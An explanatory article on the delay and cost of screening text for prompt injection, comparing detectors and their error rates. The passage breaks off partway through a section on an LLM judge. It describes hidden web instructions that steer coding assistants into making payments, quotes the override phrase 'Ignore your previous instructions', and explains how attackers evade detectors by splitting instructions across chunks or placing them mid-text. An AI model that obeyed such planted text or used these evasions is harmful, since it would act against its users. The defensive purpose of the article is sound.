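# Latency and cost budgets of inline prompt injection screening in production

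## What inline screening is and how its delay and cost are measured

Inline screening checks text for prompt injection while an application built on a language model is running, before the model acts on the text. Prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. A separate program, the detector, reads the text and labels it as an attack or benign, often with a score. One run of a detector on one piece of text is a scan. Each scan takes time and computing power, which costs money, and an application that screens everything it reads may run many scans.

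Attackers can type an injection straight into a chat window or plant it in content that the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. The second method is called indirect injection. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, describes a website that posed as the documentation for a fake Python library, requests-secure-v2, and targeted AI coding assistants looking for it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers pushed their pages up the search results and used styling code to hide the instructions from human readers. An assistant that fetched the page would read an instruction to make a payment along with the documentation.

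Hiding the text this way is common. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a web-wide survey in which about 70 percent of the injected instructions found were in page code that browsers do not display. Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections in a large public archive of web pages rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were crude.

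### The path of a request

An agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in a loop. At each step the model either reports back to the user or issues a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something, such as opening a page or sending an email. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, a study of agents that operate a web browser, point to the return of a tool's output as the moment when untrusted text can enter. In the coding example, a request passes four places where an operator might put a scan:

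1. The user's message arrives. A scan here delays everything that follows.
2. The model issues a tool call to fetch the documentation page. A scan of the call's contents can catch a model that an attacker has already misled.
3. The page comes back. A scan here is the one that can stop the hidden instruction before the model reads it.
4. The model writes its answer. A scan here holds the answer back from the user.

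In synchronous scanning, the simplest arrangement, the application waits for a verdict at each of these points before continuing, so the delays add up. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with every tool call, and a complex task may take dozens of them.

Few systems scan at all four. Zhang and colleagues mark each tool that might return outside text and scan every use of a marked tool, but don't check tools that only compute something. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a detector in production at Uber that checks only the user's message and the final answer. They built it to defend against malicious users. It would not scan the poisoned documentation page, only the answer that the page had influenced. The "delay of screening" is therefore a different quantity in the two systems, whatever detectors they use.

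### Detectors and their errors

Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A detector's window is the longest text it can process in one pass, often 512 tokens for the smallest models. With a 512-token window, a page of 5,000 tokens needs ten scans.

An encoder classifier is a small BERT-style model that processes text in one pass and returns a score without generating any words. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, is a well-known example.

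An LLM judge is a general-purpose generative model that an operator prompts to decide whether a text contains an attack. It needs no special training. It can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but this takes longer.

A guard model is a generative model fine-tuned for detection. It usually falls between the other two in size and cost. For example, *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) presents a detector with half a billion parameters, built for assistants that look up documents before answering.

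Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, measured about 0.04 seconds per prompt for encoder classifiers and 1.4 to 5.9 seconds for LLM judges.

Two rates describe how often a detector is right. Recall is the share of attacks that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign texts that it flags:

recall = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks

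false positive rate = benign texts flagged ÷ all benign texts

When a detector returns a score, the operator picks the threshold above which a text counts as an attack. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, the share of attacks caught, and the share of benign texts flagged. Zhang and colleagues set theirs to flag 1 percent of benign pages and note that accepting 5 or 10 percent would improve recall significantly.

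Benign text vastly outnumbers attacks, so even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If an agent fleet reads 100,000 harmless pages and 10 poisoned ones, a detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate raises 9 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. When Google searched the web for injections by pattern, most of the hits were false alarms from research papers, teaching material and security articles that quoted attacks to explain them. False alarms also take time, because a person or a system has to review them.

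### Where the time of one scan goes

Added latency is the extra time that a user or an agent waits because of screening. For a single scan it has three parts:

added latency = network time + queue time + model time

Network time is how long data takes to travel from the application to the detector and back. It is close to zero when both run on the same machine, but it can be long enough to rule out a remote detector. Pal and colleagues tried models behind the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces and found that network and serving overhead kept the models from reliably finishing within 100 milliseconds. Uber then restricted its search to models it could run itself.

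Queue time is the wait for a machine that is busy with other texts. In *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft vocabulary submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Gaikwad (2026) notes that this wait approaches zero under light load and can be the largest part of the delay under heavy load. A detector that is fast in a test under light load may therefore be slow during busy periods in production.

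Model time is the time spent on computation. It grows with the length of the input, roughly in proportion for generative models, which also take longer with each token they output. Uber's detector is a generative model that outputs a single token, allow or block, so nearly all of its model time is spent processing the input.

When a detector writes an explanation as well as a verdict label, its reported latency depends on which output is timed. *Protect* (2025), which presents a guard system for businesses, distinguishes the time until the label appears (a median of 65 milliseconds for text) from the time until the explanation is complete. The application can act on the label before the explanation is complete.

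The simplest way to measure added latency is to run the application with the detector on, then off, and subtract. Gaikwad defines guardrail overhead this way. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports such a comparison for a safeguard for streamed answers rather than an injection detector. With a 1,000-token prompt, the first token of the answer appeared after 104 milliseconds without the safeguard and 127 with it, a difference of about 23. The added time hardly changed with prompt length, from 22 milliseconds at 128 tokens to 25 at 2,048, but it fell from 87 percent of the unscreened time to 13 percent, because a percentage overhead depends as much on the main model as on the detector.

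Published figures also differ in what they leave out. Uber's exclude network time. Le and colleagues ran their encoder classifiers on a local Apple M2 chip but their LLM judges on hosted services, so the judges' times presumably include a network trip. Gaikwad's draft forbids direct comparison of figures taken at different boundaries. People often make such comparisons anyway, but a twofold gap between two published detectors may not reflect a real difference between them.

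### The median and the slow tail

Delay varies between requests, and an average doesn't show how much, so the usual summary is a pair of percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the p50, or median, and 99 percent finish within the p99. The slowest requests are called the tail.

AMD published a log from a 2026 benchmark run of a large language model that shows the typical shape. The time to the first token was:

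| Measure | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| p50 | 187 |
| Mean | 201 |
| p95 | 298 |
| p99 | 675 |
| p99.9 | 931 |

The mean is close to the median and doesn't show that one request in a hundred takes more than three times as long. Detector latency follows a similar pattern. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average of 33 milliseconds for its detector and a p99 of 99 milliseconds. That p99 comes from 1,000 queries, so it depends on the ten slowest. Gaikwad gives 1,000 as the minimum sample size for a p99 worth reporting.

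Tail latency matters more to users than the average because they send many requests and notice one answer that hangs more than a 10-millisecond speedup in the rest. If slow requests occur at random, someone who sends 20 messages in a day has an 18 percent chance of at least one delay beyond the p99 (1 − 0.99²⁰). After 100 messages, the chance is 63 percent.

Problems also show up first in the tail, so an operator who watches only the median can miss them. When Pal and colleagues raised the load on one machine from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median rose from 19 to 25 milliseconds, a change no user could detect. The p99 rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, crossing the 100-millisecond mark at 30 requests a second.

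### Two formulas for cost

What a scan costs depends on who owns the machine. A provider of a hosted detector typically charges by the token:

cost per scan = tokens scanned × price per token

At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, scanning a 1,500-token page costs $0.00015, and scanning a million such pages costs $150. The token count must also include the detector's instructions, which an LLM judge processes again with every text. At Uber, fixed instructions and policy text make up about 93 percent of the detector's input tokens. With the same ratio and no discount for repeated text, a customer of a hosted judge would pay for 1,000 input tokens to screen a 70-token message. Providers also charge for the judge's output tokens, usually at a higher price.

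An operator who rents or owns the machine pays by the hour, whatever passes through it:

cost per scan = hourly price of the machine ÷ scans per hour

Throughput is the number of scans a machine completes in a given time, and it is easily confused with speed. Rai's guard model took 293 to 404 milliseconds to handle a single request, depending on the serving software. When Rai ran many texts through the model together in batches, the time averaged 37 milliseconds per text. Users would wait longer than that, because each text waits for its whole batch to finish, but 37 milliseconds is the right figure for calculating cost. At that rate, a machine completes about 97,000 scans an hour, against 8,900 if it handles one request at a time at 404 milliseconds each. If the machine costs $2 an hour, also an assumed price, a million scans cost about $21 with batching and $224 without it.

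Scans per hour here means scans actually run, so a machine that is idle half the time costs twice as much per scan as it would at the benchmark rate.

### A latency budget for chat

A latency budget is the time that screening may take before the application becomes too slow. For a chat assistant that shows its answer as it writes, the natural limit is the wait for the first word:

screening budget = target for the first word − main model's own time to the first word

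In 2025, MLCommons, the consortium that runs the MLPerf speed benchmarks, introduced an interactive chat test with a p99 limit of 450 milliseconds for the first token. The earlier limit for the same model was 2 seconds. MLCommons based the new test's limits on industry research, user surveys and performance data from services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity.

If a chat application's main model has the delays in AMD's log, it takes 187 milliseconds on a median request, which leaves 263 milliseconds of a 450-millisecond target for screening. An encoder classifier that takes 40 milliseconds fits easily, even with a network trip, but a judge that takes over a second does not. At the p99, the main model alone takes 675 milliseconds, 225 over the target, so the operator must speed up the model, accept a looser target or run the scan without making the user wait for it.

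Subtracting one p99 from another is slightly cautious, because a slow scan and a slow model response do not often coincide. If 99 percent of scans finish within one limit and 99 percent of model responses finish within another, at least 98 percent of requests finish within the sum of the two limits.

MLCommons (2026) allows more time in its interactive tests of newer and larger models, with p99 limits of 1.5 seconds for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 seconds for GPT-OSS 120B. With a 2-second limit, the same application would have 1,325 milliseconds for screening even in its slow tail. The fastest judge that Le and colleagues timed took slightly longer than that.

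There is also some evidence that users mind waiting less than engineers assume. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan and Yin, 2026), participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of a response. The delay barely changed how they used the assistant, and those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. Long waits did sometimes cause frustration or doubts about reliability. The experiment didn't test delays shorter than 2 seconds, so it can't show whether users would mind a 200-millisecond scan. Still, the results suggest that a hard limit of 450 milliseconds is more an industry convention than a limit on what users will tolerate.

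Some teams instead set the budget as a share of the application's total time. Pal and colleagues do this at Uber, where the budget comes to under 100 milliseconds per detector call for 90 percent of calls. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports a median of 61 milliseconds for all its checks combined, in a setting where the main model takes 300 to 2,000 milliseconds. That median adds about 20 percent to the model's shortest response time and about 3 percent to its longest.

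## Encoder classifiers: the cost of one pass through a small model

Two well-known encoder classifiers are Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and a model from the security company Protect AI, now in its second version. Both companies fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a general-purpose encoder from Microsoft, on examples of attacks and benign text. On a GPU, models of this size typically take 10 to 20 milliseconds to scan a short text.

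### From text to verdict

A scan has four steps:

1. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
2. The model looks up a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each token and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, often 12. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, so that the vector for "ignore" comes to depend on whether "previous instructions" follows it. One trip through the stack is a forward pass.
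3. A small final layer turns the result into two numbers, *a* for attack and *b* for benign, and a standard formula converts them into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The application compares the score with its threshold.

The formula in step 3 is:

score = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If *a* is 2 and *b* is −1, the score is 0.95. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a text that starts with "Ignore your previous instructions."

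The usage example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* sets the threshold at 0.5. Changing the threshold adds no computing time but can change the results a great deal. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) rates a small detector by F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased the detector's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92 on a set of 50 texts, but 0.92 was the best result from trying many thresholds on those same texts. On 200 new texts, the best F1 was 0.71. Half of these were benign, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67.

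### Why one pass is cheap

A forward pass consists mostly of multiplication. Each parameter in the layers multiplies one number and adds the product to a running total, once for every token, so:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The parameter count used to estimate computation leaves out the vocabulary table, because the model only looks up vectors there. Protect AI's model has 184 million parameters, but only 86 million are in its layers, so processing a full 512-token window takes about 88 billion operations. A guard model with 8 billion parameters takes 8.2 trillion operations for the same text, 93 times as many.

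A generative model makes another pass through its parameters for every token it writes, and these passes can't run in parallel because each one depends on the token before. An encoder classifier avoids these extra passes because it doesn't write an answer. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 15 defences by IBM researchers, reports that the chat model Vicuna-13B took 0.49 seconds to check a prompt and answer yes or no, but 5.6 seconds to write a full response on the same GPU.

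For models this small, the formula overstates the time saved by shrinking them further, because part of every scan is fixed overhead, such as launching many small GPU operations one after another. In *Semalith v1.4*, Addagada (2026) timed a DeBERTa classifier at 11.6 milliseconds for 256 tokens and 7.9 for 128, so half the text took about two thirds of the time. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) measured 16.0 milliseconds for the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 and 16.1 for the 86-million version. The smaller version does about a quarter of the arithmetic, which may let a busy machine complete more scans, but it returned a single verdict almost no faster.

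### Long documents and the window

Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's model both have a 512-token window, so they scan longer documents in pieces. The pieces often overlap, so that a short instruction that crosses a boundary still appears whole in one of them. The number of scans is:

scans = (tokens − overlap) ÷ (window − overlap), rounded up

For a 3,000-token page, about 2,250 words, this gives:

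| Window (tokens) | Overlap (tokens) | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 6 |
| 512 | 128 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 4 |
| 2,048 | 0 | 2 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 1 |

Six consecutive scans at 18 milliseconds each take about 110 milliseconds. Meta recommends scanning the pieces in parallel, which reduces latency but not the total computation. Addagada's classifier processed eight 256-token texts together in 18.4 milliseconds.

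More pieces also mean more chances of a false alarm. Suppose an application blocks a page when any piece crosses the threshold, and each benign piece has an independent 1 percent chance of crossing it. A benign page of six pieces then has a 5.9 percent chance of being blocked (1 − 0.99⁶).

Some detectors discard any text beyond their input limit. Addagada's classifier cuts every text at 256 tokens, or about 1,000 characters, so it would miss an instruction at the bottom of a web page. Scanning the text in pieces avoids this, but an attacker can spread an instruction across the pieces so thinly that none looks suspicious, and the main model, with its far longer window, could still put it together. Neves and colleagues cite a 2026 attack of this kind, Prompt Overflow, with a 100 percent success rate against the larger Prompt Guard 2.

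A detector with a longer window is less exposed to both problems but costs more to run. Attention compares every token with every other token, so its work grows with the square of the length:

attention operations ≈ 4 × layers × vector length × tokens²

In a standard encoder with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, attention adds about 11 percent to the rest of the computation at 512 tokens and equals it at about 4,700 tokens. Scanning 8,192 tokens in one pass therefore takes about 2.5 times as many operations as scanning them in 16 pieces of 512 tokens.

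In *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) timed an encoder with a 32,000-token window on an AMD MI300X, a large data-centre GPU. The encoder took 9 to 14 milliseconds for texts of up to 512 tokens, 259 for 16,000 tokens and 756 for 32,000. The long runs depended on FlashAttention, which computes attention without storing the whole table of comparisons between tokens. Without it, the table takes about 1.5 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens and 24 at 32,000, more than was free on a GPU that also ran the main model. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes the same open-source project, reports that a long-window encoder on a smaller Nvidia L4 GPU took a median of 3.5 seconds for 8,000 tokens and ran out of memory with ten requests at once.

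Liu and colleagues avoid most of this computation by shortening the text first. Their software ranks sentences by word statistics and position, then keeps the best ones, up to 512 tokens in total. Ranking a 16,000-token prompt takes about 19 milliseconds. They report no loss of accuracy, but they tuned the ranking on 384 test cases built from Wikipedia. The ranking also favours sentences near the beginning and end of a text. An attacker who knows this can put the injection in the middle, where the software is most likely to discard it before the scan, while the main model still receives the full text.

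### Measured speeds

Zizzo and colleagues published a broad set of timings in early 2025. They ran 100 random prompts through each detector one at a time and repeated this ten times. They used an Nvidia V100, a GPU that was already several years old, and don't report prompt lengths.

| Detector | Hardware | Milliseconds per text | Texts per second | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | GPU | 12 | 143 | 0.4 |
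| Protect AI v2 | GPU | 18 | 55 | 0.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | GPU | 141 | 7.6 | 16.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | GPU | 950 | 1.4 | 16.3 |
| LangKit | GPU | 12 | 170 | 0.1 |
| LangKit | CPU, 10 cores | 110 | 12 | 0.1 |

Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3.0 are guard models with about 8 billion parameters. LangKit is a simpler tool that uses a small encoder to turn a text into a vector and compares it with the vectors of known attacks.

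BERT's average time and average speed look inconsistent, since 12 milliseconds per text would allow only 83 texts a second. A few very slow runs probably raised the average time but barely affected the average speed, so a typical BERT scan in this test took closer to 7 milliseconds.

At an assumed GPU price of $2 an hour, a million scans cost about $10 with Protect AI's model and about $73 with Llama Guard 2. Scanning a million 3,000-token pages with Protect AI's model, at six scans each, would cost about $61. Memory use also affects cost, since Llama Guard 2 fills half of the V100's 32 gigabytes, while an encoder classifier can share a GPU with other models.

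Moving LangKit from the GPU to ten CPU cores made each scan about nine times slower and cut throughput by a factor of 14. Protect AI found a similar gap when it tested its own model. On a small Amazon cloud server without a GPU, a scan took an average of 213 milliseconds, or 104 after conversion to ONNX, a model format with a faster runtime. On a GPU server with ONNX, a scan took 7.65 milliseconds. At 104 milliseconds each, scanning six pieces of a page in sequence takes more than 0.6 seconds, so a CPU that is fast enough for short chat messages may be too slow for an agent that reads web pages.

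These tests used an input length of 384, with no unit given. If the unit is characters, the text had only about 100 tokens, and a full window would take longer. The throughput column is also misleading. It is labelled QPS, which usually means "queries per second", but the 50,217 listed for the fastest set-up is the input length divided by the time per scan. At 7.65 milliseconds per scan, the true rate is about 131 scans a second.

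Datta and Rajasekar built larger classifiers, with about 400 million parameters and windows of up to 8,192 tokens. Their best model, Raudra, averaged 19 milliseconds on one test set and 39 on another. The texts in the slower set were presumably longer, but the paper gives neither their lengths nor the hardware. The final scoring step can also add a lot of time. When they replaced the small final layer with a random forest, a large set of decision trees, the classifier averaged 100 milliseconds across five test sets. The same encoder with XGBoost, another tree method, averaged 25.

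Neves and colleagues' GuardNet detector takes about 50 milliseconds on a desktop CPU, though they don't state the length of the texts. It averages the scores of three small recurrent networks with about 47 million parameters in total. Recurrent networks are an older design than BERT-style models and process tokens in sequence. The detector runs inside the web application, which removes the network trip.

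Much lighter detectors exist for narrow jobs. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents one for injections that wait for a trigger before they act. The detector looks up ready-made word vectors and does only one short calculation per window of text. On a laptop CPU, it scanned emails of 100 to 500 words in 0.9 to 2.9 milliseconds and 2,000-word documents in under 10 milliseconds.

### What the speed gives up

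Training data seems to affect a classifier's accuracy at least as much as model size does, even though a small model can hold less knowledge about language than a large one. Zizzo and colleagues fine-tuned a DeBERTa classifier with the same architecture as Protect AI's model and almost the same time per scan. On their main test, it caught 96 percent of attacks and Protect AI's caught 22 percent, but theirs had an advantage because its training data came from the same collections as the test. On other collections, theirs caught 91 percent and Protect AI's caught 55 percent, and almost half of the alarms from their classifier were false. Granite Guardian 3.0 took 50 times as long and caught 94 percent, and a larger share of its alarms were false. Most of the attacks in these tests were harmful requests typed by users, not injections hidden in documents.

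Zhuowen Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests 15 detectors on the kind of text that an agent's tools return. The detectors date from 2023 to 2026, and nearly all have fewer than 600 million parameters. Liu took the tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two sets of simulated tasks for agents. Both include a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu could replay the calls without a language model and record the results. Because no attacks were planted, the 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench were certain to be benign.

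Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. In AgentDojo, Liu put the attacks in the places its designers had provided for them, such as calendar entries. τ-bench has no such places, so Liu added attack text to product names, which a marketplace seller could control. A third test used BIPIA, an older benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code.

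The main measure was recall at the threshold where a detector flags 1 percent of benign texts. Liu also counted a task as blocked if a detector, at its default threshold, flagged any of the task's benign outputs. Eight of the 15 detectors show the range of results, in percent:

| Detector | AgentDojo: benign outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
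|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Prismor (1.5B, generative) | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
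| Protect AI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses 98 percent of the AgentDojo attacks at this threshold. The 15 detectors' rankings on BIPIA had essentially no relation to their rankings on AgentDojo, and their rankings on the two agent benchmarks were only weakly related. Size doesn't explain the results either, since Prismor, the largest detector, did well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench.

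False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that flagged many benign outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. Tests on ordinary prose don't reveal the problem. Protect AI's model flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 30 percent of AgentDojo outputs. PIGuard flagged a tool output confirming a password change and gave it the highest possible score. AgentDojo tasks have about 3.5 tool outputs on average, so a 30 percent error rate per output is enough to block more than two thirds of tasks.

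Published error rates can also conflict for what seems to be the same detector. Addagada reports that Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flags 98 percent of benign prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries. Datta and Rajasekar measured 1.6 percent for Prompt Guard 2 on ToxicChat and 98 percent for the original Prompt Guard, so Addagada's figure is probably for the original model.

### Overlap between training and test data

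PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu searched it for BIPIA material. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, but none of the attacks in the test half, which were used to measure the 95.1 percent score. But both halves come from the same source and place attacks in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the score is weak evidence of how well PIGuard handles unfamiliar text.

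PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52 percent of the tool outputs containing an attack from its training data and 56 percent of those containing one of the nine new attacks. Nine attacks is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it inside a tool output.

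Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, does not appear to have trained on their attacks. Liu searched the five public datasets in its training data that contain injections in documents or tool outputs and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks, though the search could find only exact copies and may have missed reworded ones. The datasets did contain relevant examples, namely structured tool outputs with planted instructions.

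The same concern applies to JavelinGuard's Raudra detector. On BIPIA, Raudra caught 87 percent of attacks and flagged 22 percent of benign texts. Its recall was far higher than that of the other companies' detectors in that comparison that had usable false alarm rates. But Datta and Rajasekar list InjecGuard among their training sources, and Liu found that the InjecGuard detector returns exactly the same scores as PIGuard. If those two detectors share training data, Raudra's training data may also include BIPIA texts. Datta and Rajasekar also list Garak, a tool that generates attacks, as both a training source and a test, and Raudra's F1 on that test was 1.0.

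Small changes to the input can reduce false alarms without adding computing time. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20 to 7 percent, with almost no change in recall. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and marking τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false positive rate from 86 to 4 percent. Neither change made a poorly matched detector effective. At a 1 percent false positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3 percent of the AgentDojo attacks.

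### Showing the detector the user's request

Most encoder classifiers receive only the text to be scanned, although an instruction to send a payment may be an attack in one task and what the user asked for in another. Sheltron is the only one of the 15 detectors that can take the user's request as a separate input, and Liu tested it with and without the request. Adding the request slightly improved Sheltron's overall ranking of attacks above benign texts on AgentDojo, but recall at a 1 percent false positive rate fell from 20 to 9 percent. On τ-bench, the share of benign outputs flagged at the default threshold rose from 4 to 70 percent. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, and its developers may never have trained it for such input.

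Liu also gave the user's request to two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and asked them whether a tool output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Neither model was specially trained for detection. At a 1 percent false positive rate, Qwen caught 57 percent of attacks on AgentDojo and 54 percent on τ-bench, and Llama caught 55 and 78 percent. Llama's AgentDojo figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 27 to 75 percent. On AgentDojo, both models outperformed most of the encoders but not the best ones, and they needed far more computation per scan. Liu reports no run without the user's request, so it isn't clear how much the request contributed.

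Nearly every method missed most of the attacks that ask for a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93 percent of these in BIPIA because of its training data. The original Prompt Guard came next with 39 percent, and no other method exceeded 20 percent. All the attacks in the study came from public benchmarks, so attacks adapted to a particular detector should get past it more often than these did.

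## LLM judges: what the extra seconds cost and what they buy

An LLM judge usually takes a second or more per scan, mostly because it writes out its verdict and often several sentences of reasoning. In return, an operator can define an attack in plain language, and the judge can apply that definition to texts unlike anything in an encoder classifier's training data. The effect on accuracy varies between tests, and in some an encoder does better.

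### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A judge call has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, the text to be scanned and any context, such as the user's request. These tokens are all available at the start, so a GPU processes them in parallel. In decoding, the model writes its answer, running a full pass for each token.

Decoding is slow because the GPU must fetch every parameter from its memory to generate each token. A judge with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes, so a GPU that fetches 2 terabytes a second needs at least 8 milliseconds per output token. During prefill, one fetch serves many tokens, so the time depends on how fast the GPU does arithmetic. A 2,000-token prompt takes 32 trillion operations, which the same GPU completes in 160 milliseconds at 200 trillion operations a second. That is 0.08 milliseconds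 per prompt token, a hundredth of the minimum time for an output token.

The time for a whole call is:

judge time = time to first token + (output tokens − 1) × time per output token

The time to first token includes the network trip, any queue and prefill. A provider's charge has two parts as well:

price per scan = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a judge uses 1,000 tokens of instructions to check a 1,000-token text. It runs on a small hosted model that costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, starts to answer after 0.4 seconds and generates 200 tokens a second.

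| Answer | Output tokens | Seconds per scan | Input cost, million scans | Output cost, million scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict | 1 | 0.4 | $500 | $1.50 |
| Rationale and verdict | 200 | 1.4 | $500 | $300 |

The rationale makes the call take 3.5 times as long but cost only 1.6 times as much, because input makes up most of the bill. With a 20,000-token web page, the input would cost $5,250 per million scans, and the rationale would add less than 6 percent. An operator can therefore save time by shortening the answer, but will usually save more money by shortening the prompt or using a prefix cache for its fixed part.

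A call that asks for a short answer can still take a long time, because many recent models generate hidden reasoning first. Providers charge for that reasoning as output. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) asked several models for a simple verdict on an agent's next action. The output, including reasoning, averaged 377 tokens. Only two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 9B, answered with a single word and no reasoning.

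### What a written rationale adds

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, timed the same models with short and long answers. The team works at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells detectors. Its short prompt lists ten kinds of harmful content and asks for a 0 or a 1. A detailed prompt defines each kind, mentions attempts to bypass safety measures, and asks for a confidence score as well. A reasoning prompt adds four steps of analysis, which the model must write out. The table gives F1 on a public set of prompt injections and the average time per prompt across five sets of attacks:

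| Judge | Short: seconds | Short: F1 | Detailed: seconds | Detailed: F1 | Reasoning: seconds | Reasoning: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.846 | 0.59 | 0.874 | 1.86 | 0.936 |
| GPT-4o | 1.04 | 0.848 | 1.47 | 0.915 | 4.82 | 0.922 |
| Mistral Large | 1.28 | 0.908 | 1.64 | 0.932 | 8.69 | 0.932 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.20 | 0.933 | 4.49 | 0.945 | 8.59 | 0.960 |

The reasoning prompt took about four to seven times as long as the short one. For GPT-4o, nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the better instructions, which added 0.4 seconds. The written reasoning added another 3.3 seconds and almost no accuracy. The short prompt doesn't mention injections or jailbreaks, so some of the improvement may come from telling the judge what to look for. Gemini, however, gained more from the reasoning than from the instructions.

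Reasoning also made some judges more likely to flag benign text. On a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful, Gemini's score fell from 0.963 with the short prompt to 0.821 with the reasoning prompt, and Mistral's fell from 0.951 to 0.825. GPT-4o's score barely changed.

An encoder classifier from Vijil outscored every judge on the injection set, reaching 0.996 in 0.056 seconds. On long jailbreak prompts its F1 was only 0.451, but most of the judges did little better. All four judges in the table are now several generations old. The ratio between their times for short and long answers is more likely to hold for current models than the times themselves, because it depends mainly on how much the model writes.

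In *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), one model argues that a text is benign while another argues that it is an attack, and a third reads both arguments and decides. The paper compares this debate with a single judge, using three models small enough to run on a local computer. With Llama 3.3 8B, the debate raised the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that passed from 91 to 95 percent, but cut the share of email injections caught from 60 to 15 percent. Gemma 3 12B also let more harmless prompts through and caught fewer email injections, down from 96 to 74 percent. Phi-4 mini caught more with the debate than without it, but still only 26 percent. The longer procedure mostly made the judges more lenient, which an operator could achieve at no extra cost by raising the threshold for flagging a text, if the judge returned a usable score.

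### The GovTech study

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, runs an LLM judge in production for the public service's chatbots. Le and colleagues at the agency tested it on 929 prompts, 159 of them attacks.

They picked the 770 benign prompts by hand from real chatbot traffic and included some that look like attacks. One user pastes in the opening of a famous jailbreak and then asks for help adding up figures. Another tells the bot to ignore the earlier prompts and asks whether a taxi fare can be claimed as an expense. For the attacks, they used automated red teaming, in which one copy of GPT-4o writes an attack against a chatbot, another grades the result, and the first revises the attack. Many of the attacks hide their aim in a story, a research question, a game or a block of code.

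The judge's instructions run to several hundred words. They tell the model to disregard any fictional or academic framing and to classify the request that remains. The model then fills in a fixed form:

1. It gives a draft category and a level of harm.
2. It writes a critique of its own draft, asking, for example, whether a prompt it has flagged might be an ordinary work instruction.
3. It gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence.

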